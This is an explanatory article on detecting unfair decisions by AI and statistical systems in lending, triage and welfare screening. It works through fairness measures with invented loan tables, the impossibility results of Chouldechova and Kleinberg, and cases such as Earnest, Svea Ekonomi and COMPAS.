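# Detecting unfair decisions by AI in credit, medical triage and other high-stakes uses

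## What makes a decision by an AI system unfair?

Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patient sees a doctor first, whom to interview and whose benefit claim to investigate. Many of these systems work by prediction. Developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. The model then uses the details of a new case to estimate its outcome.

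Algorithmic fairness is the study of when the use of such estimates is unjust. In the debates that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* surveys, "fairness" has its ordinary, disputed meaning. Some people complain that a system treats them worse than others in a similar position. Others complain that it treats them worse than it should, regardless of how it treats anyone else, for example because it is inaccurate or because nobody can explain the result. Most testing deals with the first kind of complaint, which is comparative, and especially with protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

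### One loan application

The Icelandic bank Íslandsbanki says in *Automated decision making* that its automatic credit assessment uses data including income, living expenses, payment history, assets, debts and a file from a credit information agency.

Outsiders usually can't see how a lender processes applications, but a US settlement describes one lender's process in some detail. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies. According to these allegations, Earnest first applied "knockout rules", fixed conditions that led to automatic refusal. One rule, in force until June 2023, rejected anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before considering their ability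 to repay. A model then gave each remaining applicant a score, which determined the recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and approving applicants who score above it. Where to set the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a lender gains *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *l* on one that ends in default. If the chance of repayment is *p*, lending is profitable on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of £1,000 and a loss of £9,000, the threshold is 90 per cent, so the lender refuses some people who are very likely to repay. This threshold comes from the lender's gains and losses, not from the statistics, and it does not account for what applicants lose when they are refused.

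The terms of a loan also matter, as well as whether it is approved. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2023), points out in its guidance on fairness in AI that a system that can only approve or refuse may grant loans to vulnerable people on terms they cannot sustain.

Staff can make decisions unfair when they override a model inconsistently. Until 2018, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to agree. An underwriter could give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm, even if the score pointed to a higher rate. No written policy covered how to make such exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a system's output more than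 they should, a tendency known as automation bias.

The lender learns the outcome months or years later, when the borrower repays or defaults, and only for people who got a loan. It never learns what the refused applicants would have done, which is a serious gap in the evidence for any test of fairness. For each application, the settlement requires Earnest to keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision, the price and any later default.

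### Predictions against outcomes

Testers compare what a system predicted with what happened. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and we assume for now that testers know which ones.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay, approved | 640 true positives | 60 false positives | 700 |
| Predicted to default, refused | 160 false negatives | 140 true negatives | 300 |
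| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table, and most of the argument about fairness is over which of them should be equal between groups.

| Quantity | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who would repay | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| True positive rate | Among those who would repay, the share approved | 640 / 800 = 80% |
| False negative rate | Among those who would repay, the share refused | 160 / 800 = 20% |
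| False positive rate | Among those who would default, the share approved | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | Among those predicted to repay, the share who would | 640 / 700 = 91% |

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved loans that are bad. The false positive rate here is 30 per cent, because the 60 bad loans went to 30 per cent of the people who would default. Those same loans make up less than 9 per cent of the loans approved. Raising the threshold moves people from the top row to the bottom one, so the lender makes fewer bad loans but turns away more good borrowers. It moves nobody between the columns, because those depend on whether applicants would actually repay.

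"Positive" means only that a person has, or is predicted to have, the outcome the system predicts. In this example that outcome is repayment, so a positive prediction is good news and the person harmed is the false negative, a borrower who would have repaid but was refused a loan. In welfare fraud screening the outcome is fraud, so a positive prediction is bad news and the person harmed is the false positive, an honest claimant under investigation. In triage the outcome is urgent illness, and the false negative is an urgently ill patient left waiting, an error clinicians call undertriage. Even in credit, the labels swap if the developer builds the model to predict default instead of repayment.

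How a prediction is used matters as much as what it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending and wrongly flags Black prisoners more often than white ones. This looks unfair to the Black prisoners if those flagged are kept in prison, but not if they are offered helpful services.

### When an error is unfair, and when accuracy is

Definitions of bias often combine error and injustice. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) includes both "unjust" and "inaccurate" in a single list of outcomes. The two overlap, but a test has to distinguish between them.

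The applicants in the earlier example might form two groups of 500, each with 400 people who would repay. If 80 of the 160 good borrowers whom the system refused come from each group, both groups have a false negative rate of 20 per cent. The people wrongly refused have reason to complain, but neither group has more of them than the other. If 40 come from the first group and 120 from the second, the rates are 10 and 30 per cent, though the total number of errors may be the same. This is why the ICO warns that an overall error rate of 10 per cent can hide much worse results for minorities, and recommends separate figures for each group and for overlapping groups, such as Black women.

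However, a gap does not prove unfairness. If the split had been 78 and 82, the false negative rates would differ by one percentage point, which chance alone would often produce in groups of this size. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, call a system biased if any widely accepted fairness measure shows a disparity other than zero. Taken literally, that rule would label almost every system biased, because two groups of real people hardly ever yield identical figures. A disparity is better treated as a reason to investigate further.

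Some errors are arbitrary but don't fall on any protected group. Suppose that, by coincidence, several borrowers called Jamila defaulted in the data a bank used to build its model, so the model gives a low score to the next Jamila, who is a good risk. (If the name stands in for race, that is a different problem.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one if every other lender uses the same tool, because Jamila then cannot borrow anywhere. No test of a single bank's decisions would reveal that the other lenders also reject her.

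The reverse case is harder: a system may be accurate and still unjust. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans. A model that correctly reflects this will give them lower scores on average, even if it has no record of anyone's race. If past discrimination caused the difference in wealth, Hellman argues, a bank that acts on those scores compounds the earlier wrong. She treats this as a reason against doing so, which other reasons may outweigh. So the argument does not oblige a bank to lend to people who will probably default, and it leaves open how much weight the reason should carry. What it does rule out is the defence that a system must be fair because its predictions come true. (Whether they do come true is itself uncertain where the records used to check them are misleading.)

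### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers in the United States distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent.

A Finnish case is a clear example of the first. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. It scored him on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, giving points for each according to how common bad credit records were among people like him. Men got fewer points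 than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company would have given him credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against the company in 2018 and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal found "direct multiple discrimination"; direct discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate treatment. The tribunal rejected the scoring method even though men default more often than women. Kirsi Pimiä, the ombudsman who brought the case, said in a statement published by Equinet that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring.

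The Earnest case is an example of alleged disparate impact. Until September 2017, the company's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The rule was the same for everyone and did not mention race, but the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of it, and so to be refused or offered worse terms. The state relied partly on federal credit law, although the federal government itself has stopped using disparate-impact analysis in fair-lending cases, according to the National Law Review.

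### Why deleting sex or race is not enough

Removing the protected characteristic from the inputs does not always make a decision fair, because other inputs can act as proxies, variables that stand in for the missing one. Removal would have changed the Finnish decision, but it would not have addressed the use of colleges' default rates.

A lender that deletes group membership from its data can still disadvantage a group by using postcodes, as an invented example shows. The lender has 500 past borrowers from group A, of whom 90 per cent repaid, and 500 from group B, of whom 80 per cent repaid. In group B, 400 borrowers live in the north of the town and 100 in the south, while in group A, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners repay at the same rate. The lender deletes group membership but keeps the postcode. Its data then show that 82 per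 cent of northerners repaid (320 from B and 90 from A, out of 500) and 88 per cent of southerners. If it sets a threshold of 85 per cent, it refuses everyone in the north, which excludes 80 per cent of group B but only 20 per cent of group A. Of the 400 people in group B whom it refuses, 320 would have repaid.

Real models use many more inputs, and each may be only weakly related to sex or ethnicity. Together they can identify a person's group quite reliably, so removing one or two suspicious variables may change little. Some proxies are hard to guess in advance. For example, the ICO imagines a model that links creditworthiness to correct capital letters in the application form and so penalises people with dyslexia. It recommends a "proxy analysis", a search for inputs that track protected characteristics. The developer may then remove or adjust those inputs.

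The definition of a proxy is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account on which an input is a proxy for race only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with race. The postcode in the invented town meets that test, but a real US ZIP code probably does not, because it also reflects wealth and income, which directly affect repayment. On another account, the ZIP code is a proxy because housing discrimination helped create its correlation with race. This account better explains why people object to the use of ZIP codes, but to apply it a tester must know where a correlation came from, which can't be determined from lending data alone.

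### Assurance

Assurance means stating what a system must do, gathering evidence that it does so, and having someone check that evidence. The term comes from accountancy. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. It advises organisations to combine several techniques over the system's life because no single one is enough.

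A system's average accuracy can hide unfair decisions. The system in the table above judges 780 of 1,000 applicants correctly. A rule that approved everybody would be correct for about 800, so accuracy would favour a system that does no screening. The accuracy could also be 78 per cent whether wrongful refusals were spread evenly or one group suffered three times as many as the other. Testing only the model also misses the rules and human judgements around it. Earnest's immigration rule refused people before they had a full score, and the company's underwriters could change the result afterwards. The Attorney General alleged that the company had failed to test either its models or its underwriters' judgements for unfair effects.

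Assurance runs through five stages, though organisations divide them up in different ways.

1. **Specification.** Before building or buying a system, the organisation writes down its purpose, the groups to compare, the errors that matter most and the size of gap that would block release.
2. **Testing before release.** Developers run the system on past cases that they did not use to build it, and work out the rates separately for each group.
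3. **Pilot.** The system handles a limited number of live cases, or runs alongside staff without affecting decisions, so that evaluators can see how it behaves with current applicants and real caseworkers.
4. **Monitoring.** After launch the organisation goes on measuring, because applicants and economic conditions change and a model can become less accurate for one group than it was. The ICO also advises keeping count of the decisions that staff override and of those that people challenge as unfair.
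5. **Outside audit.** Someone independent of the developer and the user examines the evidence and, ideally, the system.

Outside scrutiny matters because companies may not follow their own rules. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending standards, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the officer never received one. However, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of assurance services on the British market as unclear, and reports that firms may withhold information that auditors need, either to protect commercial secrets or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose.

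## Which measures of fairness exist, and what does each demand?

Most fairness measures require one rate, such as the approval rate, to be equal in every group. They differ in which people are counted when calculating the rate, so the same decisions can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and in group B, 600 would. The lender's model sorts them as follows.

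| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 480 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 120 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 140 | 340 |
| Approval rate | 780 / 1,000 = 78% | 540 / 1,000 = 54% |
| True positive rate | 720 / 800 = 90% | 480 / 600 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 200 = 30% | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value | 720 / 780 = 92.3% | 480 / 540 = 88.9% |

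In the formulas below, *G* is the applicant's group, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model predicts repayment and the lender approves. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. The condition after the bar limits which applicants are counted.

### Equal approval rates

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

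P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

Judged by approval rates alone, the model is unfair to group B, because it approves 54 per cent of applicants in B and 78 per cent in the other group. This measure treats the gap as unfair whatever the reason for it. A tester can check it as soon as the lender has made its decisions, because it doesn't depend on who goes on to repay. This helps when repayment records are missing or suspect.

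The main weakness of demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, an objection raised in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). This lender could approve 780 people from group B at random, of whom about 468 would repay and 312 would take on loans they could not repay. The approval rates would then match, but creditworthy applicants in B would have a 78 per cent chance of approval, against 90 per cent in A. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists a deliberate version among discriminatory practices, in which a firm does business with the wrong members of a group, possibly to prove a point.

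Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction, because a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Hardt and colleagues think this counts heavily against the measure. The strength of the objection depends on why the repayment rates differ. If discrimination by employers lowered incomes in group B, there is a case for a measure that even a perfect predictor can fail.

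A tester has to tolerate some gap between real groups, and the best-known tolerance comes from American employment law. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, issued guidelines that generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of "adverse impact", a disparity that the employer must then justify. Applied to the lender, this four-fifths rule requires:

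P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B) / P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) ≥ 0.8

The lender's ratio is 54/78, or 0.69, so it fails. The perfect model would fail too, at 60/80, or 0.75.

The four-fifths figure is only a rule of thumb. Under the EEOC guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of candidates unusual. The ratio also depends on whether the tester compares approvals or refusals. A lender that approved 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would pass with an approval ratio of 0.84, although it would be refusing the second group four times as often as the first.

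The guidelines cover employment, not lending. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda had projected the change would take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department's opinion does not change the Act or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes.

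### Equal error rates

A creditworthy applicant has a more specific complaint: the lender approves a smaller share of creditworthy people in one group than in the other. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, therefore compares true positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 90 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. The model is again unfair to B, where a creditworthy applicant is twice as likely to be refused. The gap is 10 points rather than 24 because the comparison no longer includes people who would default. To close it, the lender could lower the threshold for group B until it approved 540 of the group's 600 good borrowers. But it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which may itself be disparate treatment.

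A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity. But the tester has to know who would have repaid, including people who never got a loan, and has to trust the records of actual borrowers. The measure also leaves out everyone who would default.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, brings those people in. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

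The lender approves 30 per cent of future defaulters in A but only 15 per cent in B. If any loan is a benefit, this is a further unfairness to B, because the lender is more generous to A whether or not the applicant would repay. But if a loan that ends in default harms the borrower, the gap is unfair to A. Someone still has to decide which group is worse off, because the formula gives only the size of the gap.

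Looking at both gaps helps identify the cause. Here both rates are higher in A, as they would be if A had a lower threshold. If B instead had a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, it would be more likely that the model is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in B, and the remedy would be better data rather than a different threshold.

Satisfying equalized odds can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the lender has only the model's yes-or-no predictions. It can satisfy the measure using the method of Hardt and colleagues, which overrules some predictions at random. The lender refuses about 8 per cent of the people in A whom the model would approve, and approves about 15 per cent of the people in B whom the model would refuse. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 83 per cent and a false positive rate of 28 per cent. But 56 people in A who would have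 repaid are randomly refused loans, and 51 of the 69 people in B who gain loans would default. A lender with the underlying scores can usually do better, although it may still need some randomness.

Hardt and colleagues also estimated what each measure would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender broke even on borrowers with an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. When it used one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than their white or Asian counterparts. Demographic parity reversed the gap. The lender kept the following shares of the most it could earn with no fairness rule:

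| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures are not a forecast for a real bank, because they count default on any account. That is far more common than default on a particular new loan, which happened only about 2 per cent of the time at the same score. The researchers chose the broader definition because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

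Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because it stopped the lender from benefiting from its more accurate predictions about white applicants. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because a lender that loses money when it predicts badly for a small group has a reason to collect better data on that group. Under an unconstrained model, the group's good borrowers suffer from the bad predictions instead. The incentive seems plausible, but lenders might also respond by lending less, and a simulation with old scores can't show which they would do.

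### Equally reliable approvals and scores

A lender can check from its own books how many approved borrowers repaid. Predictive parity requires that share, the positive predictive value, to be equal:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B)

In the example, 92.3 per cent of approved borrowers in A repay, against 88.9 per cent in B. This gap is small but in the opposite direction, so it looks as if the lender demanded more of group A. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out a stricter version that also requires refusals to be equally reliable. Of the 220 people refused in A, 80 would have repaid, or 36 per cent. In B the figure is 120 out of 460, or 26 per cent. A refusal is therefore more likely to be a mistake in A, even though a good borrower in A is less likely to be refused. This is because group A contains more good borrowers, so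 they make up a larger share of the people refused.

Predictive parity matters most when officials act on predictions about people. If fraud flags are wrong more often for one group, an investigator who gives every flag the same weight will suspect too many honest people in that group.

Its weakness is that it averages over everyone above the threshold, so it can suggest a double standard where there isn't one. To see this, a tester has to look at the scores behind the decisions. Calibration within groups requires a score to mean what it says in each group:

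P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*, for every score *s*

The approvals and refusals alone do not show whether the lender's model is calibrated. If the lender approved everyone who scored at least 80 per cent, the following scores would produce the same decisions and outcomes.

| Score | Applicants in A | Of whom would repay | Applicants in B | Of whom would repay |
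|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 640 | 608 | 320 | 304 |
| 80% | 140 | 112 | 220 | 176 |
| 40% | 180 | 72 | 140 | 56 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 320 | 64 |

This score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the lender applies one threshold to everyone. Approved borrowers in B repay less often only because more of them scored 80 rather than 95. A bank could cite this table as evidence that its model is fair, and a critic could use the same applicants to show that good borrowers in B get twice their share of refusals. Such conflicts are common when base rates differ between groups.

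A calibrated score does not overstate the risk of lending to one group, but even a very crude score can be calibrated. The lender could give everyone in group A a score of 80 per cent and everyone in group B a score of 60 per cent. Both scores would be calibrated, and a threshold of 70 per cent would exclude all of group B, including the 600 people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues, who study a slightly looser version of calibration, say that it shows a score makes full use of group membership to predict, but does not protect anyone from discrimination.

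### Fairness to individuals

All the measures described so far use only group membership, outcomes, and decisions or scores. Hardt and colleagues proved that this is too little information to distinguish some very different lenders. In one scenario, the best score combines financial behaviour with race, or with a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment but also differs between races. They chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score are related in the same way in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three things must therefore give both lenders the same result, although most people would judge them differently. They conclude that passing or failing such a test does not settle whether a lender is fair.

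One response is to compare people instead of groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), for every pair of people *x* and *y*

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two people, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each possible decision for person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 90 per cent chance of a loan, the other must have at least an 85 per cent chance. This measure of fairness addresses the complaint of an applicant who was refused a loan when someone in the same position got one.

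Choosing *d* is difficult. If a regulator uses the difference between two people's calibrated scores, applicants who score 80 and 40 per cent are 0.4 apart. But the lender always approves the first and always refuses the second, a difference of 1, which breaks the rule even when both people belong to the same group. To comply while still approving everyone at 80, the lender would have to give people at 40 at least a 60 per cent chance of a loan, which would be ruinous. The regulator could instead declare the two applicants completely different, with a distance of 1, and the lender would comply without changing anything.

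Dwork and colleagues accept that finding a justified metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example in which the difference between two job applicants' experience is divided by the largest difference in the data.

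The result is easy to compute, but someone has to decide how much a year of experience should count relative to a qualification. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that individual fairness compares only similar people. If the metric places most of group B far from most of group A, the lender can treat the two groups very differently and still satisfy individual fairness.

Counterfactual fairness avoids the search for a similar person by asking what would have happened to the same applicant in another group. For someone in group B whose other details are *x*, Kusner and colleagues require:

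P(*Ŷ*(*G*←B) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = B) = P(*Ŷ*(*G*←A) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = B)

*Ŷ*(*G*←A) is the decision this person would have received as a member of group A. To estimate it, a tester needs a causal model, a set of equations describing what influences what. The tester uses the person's details to infer background traits that group membership does not affect, changes the group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on group. This goes further than the counterfactual tests used on language models, which change only a stated characteristic.

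Kusner and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race. Deleting race from the data does not help, because the insurer sets the price by car colour. In a simple linear model, adding race does help, because once the model accounts for the group's preference for red cars, the remaining variation in car colour reflects aggression.

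In lending, the same reasoning can make even perfect predictions unfair. If prejudiced employers keep members of group B out of work, and some of those members default as a result, group membership is a cause of default. A lender that predicted defaults perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but not counterfactual fairness, because some of the applicants who default would have repaid had they belonged to group A. Counterfactual fairness suits people who object to a lender passing on the effects of other people's discrimination, but it requires the lender to ignore some real differences in risk.

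The main weakness is that the tester has to assume a causal model. The lender's table of approvals and defaults fits many such models, and they can lead to different verdicts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a tester must also choose which alternative worlds to consider and how close they are to the real one. For example, the tester cannot tell from the data whether an applicant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or gone to the same school if they had been of another race.

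*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the objection in its title. The most direct way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on traits that group membership does not affect. If those traits are equally common in both groups, a lender that uses only them will approve both groups at the same rate, which it could have aimed for without a causal model.

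### Choosing a measure by the cost of errors

The best way to choose a measure is often to consider how much harm each kind of error does. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity when false negatives are the greater concern.

In medical triage, a missed emergency can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually takes up staff time and makes others wait longer. If a hospital judged a missed emergency to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it would treat a patient as urgent whenever the chance of an emergency exceeded 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The first measure to compare between groups is therefore the true positive rate, the share of urgent patients whom the system recognises as urgent. False alarms still matter, because enough of them would delay care for the patients who need it most.

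In welfare fraud screening, a false alarm is worse than a missed fraud because it can stop the payments an honest claimant needs for rent. A missed fraud costs public money but does not wrong the claimant. Testers should therefore start with the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants in each group whom the system flags. Predictive parity is a useful second check if officials treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

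Lending is less clear-cut because lenders can harm applicants by refusing those who would repay or by approving those who cannot. Equal opportunity covers only the first harm, while equalized odds covers both.

A system can also have equal rates across groups and still perform badly for all of them. A triage system that missed 30 per cent of emergencies in every group would satisfy equal opportunity, so a hospital needs a limit on the miss rate as well as on the gap between groups.

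| Measure | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does each group get approvals at the same rate? | Decisions and group membership |
| Four-fifths rule | Is any group's approval rate below 80% of the highest? | Decisions and group membership, for enough people to rule out chance |
| Equal opportunity | Do people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group? | Decisions, group membership and the true outcome for everyone who would repay, including those refused |
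| Equalized odds | Is that also true of people who would default? | Decisions, group membership and true outcomes for all applicants |
| Predictive parity | Do approved people repay equally often in each group? | Group membership and outcomes for approved applicants; for the stricter version, refused applicants too |
| Calibration within groups | Does a given score mean the same chance of repayment in each group? | Scores, group membership and outcomes across the whole range of scores |
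| Individual fairness | Do similar people get similar decisions? | Each person's details and chance of approval, and an agreed measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would the same person have got the same decision in another group? | Each person's details and group membership, and a causal model |

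## Can a system satisfy all the measures at once?

A system usually cannot satisfy all the measures at once. When two groups have different base rates, a system cannot have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value in both unless it predicts perfectly. This follows from arithmetic, so software that is more accurate but still imperfect does not remove the problem. But the arithmetic rules out only exact equality, and researchers disagree about how much that matters in practice.

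### Why different base rates force a gap

Suppose a group has *N* applicants and a base rate of *p*, so that *Np* of them would repay and *N*(1 − *p*) would default. With a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR, the lender approves TPR × *Np* good borrowers and FPR × *N*(1 − *p*) future defaulters. With a positive predictive value of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for every good borrower approved. Writing that ratio both ways gives:

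FPR × (1 − *p*) / (TPR × *p*) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show that the measures conflict:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The figures for the lender in the previous section, which has 1,000 applicants in each group, fit the identity. For group A, where 80 per cent would repay, the identity gives 4 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 0.30. For group B, where 60 per cent would repay, it gives 1.5 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.15.

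If both groups had the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors would be equal across the groups. The first factor would still be 4 in one group and 1.5 in the other, so the false positive rates would differ unless one of the last two factors were zero. That happens if the lender never approves a defaulter or never approves a good borrower.

Suppose the lender gives group B the same error rates as group A, approving 90 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of defaulters. It then approves 540 people who would repay and 120 who would not. B's predictive value falls to 540/660, or 81.8 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent in A. If the lender instead matches A's predictive value and true positive rate, it can approve only 45 of the 400 defaulters in B, or 11 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in A.

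Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates too. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, with the lender approving 78 per cent of A and 66 per cent of B. The gap closes only if the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as good borrowers, which would make its predictions useless for telling them apart.

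Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores, before anyone sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in every group. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

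The core of the argument is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let *a* be the average score of people who would repay and *b* the average score of people who would default. Then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, or:

*b* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, then *a* must be 1 and *b* must be 0, which means the scores predict perfectly. The lender's calibrated scores from the previous section are far from perfect. Good borrowers average 87 per cent in group A and 77 per cent in group B, while defaulters average 51 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B.

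When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions, but this is not guaranteed. A lender could then always meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would not distinguish one applicant from another. The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a loan officer who estimates risks by hand faces the same limit.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by the American company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

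The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is therefore someone who scored 5 or more but had no new arrest within two years.

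| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe pointed instead to the predictive values, which were nearly equal for the two groups. In a reply that ProPublica quotes, Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

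Both sides had their main figures right, and the identity shows how both sets can be true. If COMPAS had achieved the same predictive value and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that a tool with equal predictive values would show some gap in error rates. This does not show that the gap was harmless or that predictive value was the right measure to equalise.

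Critics also objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

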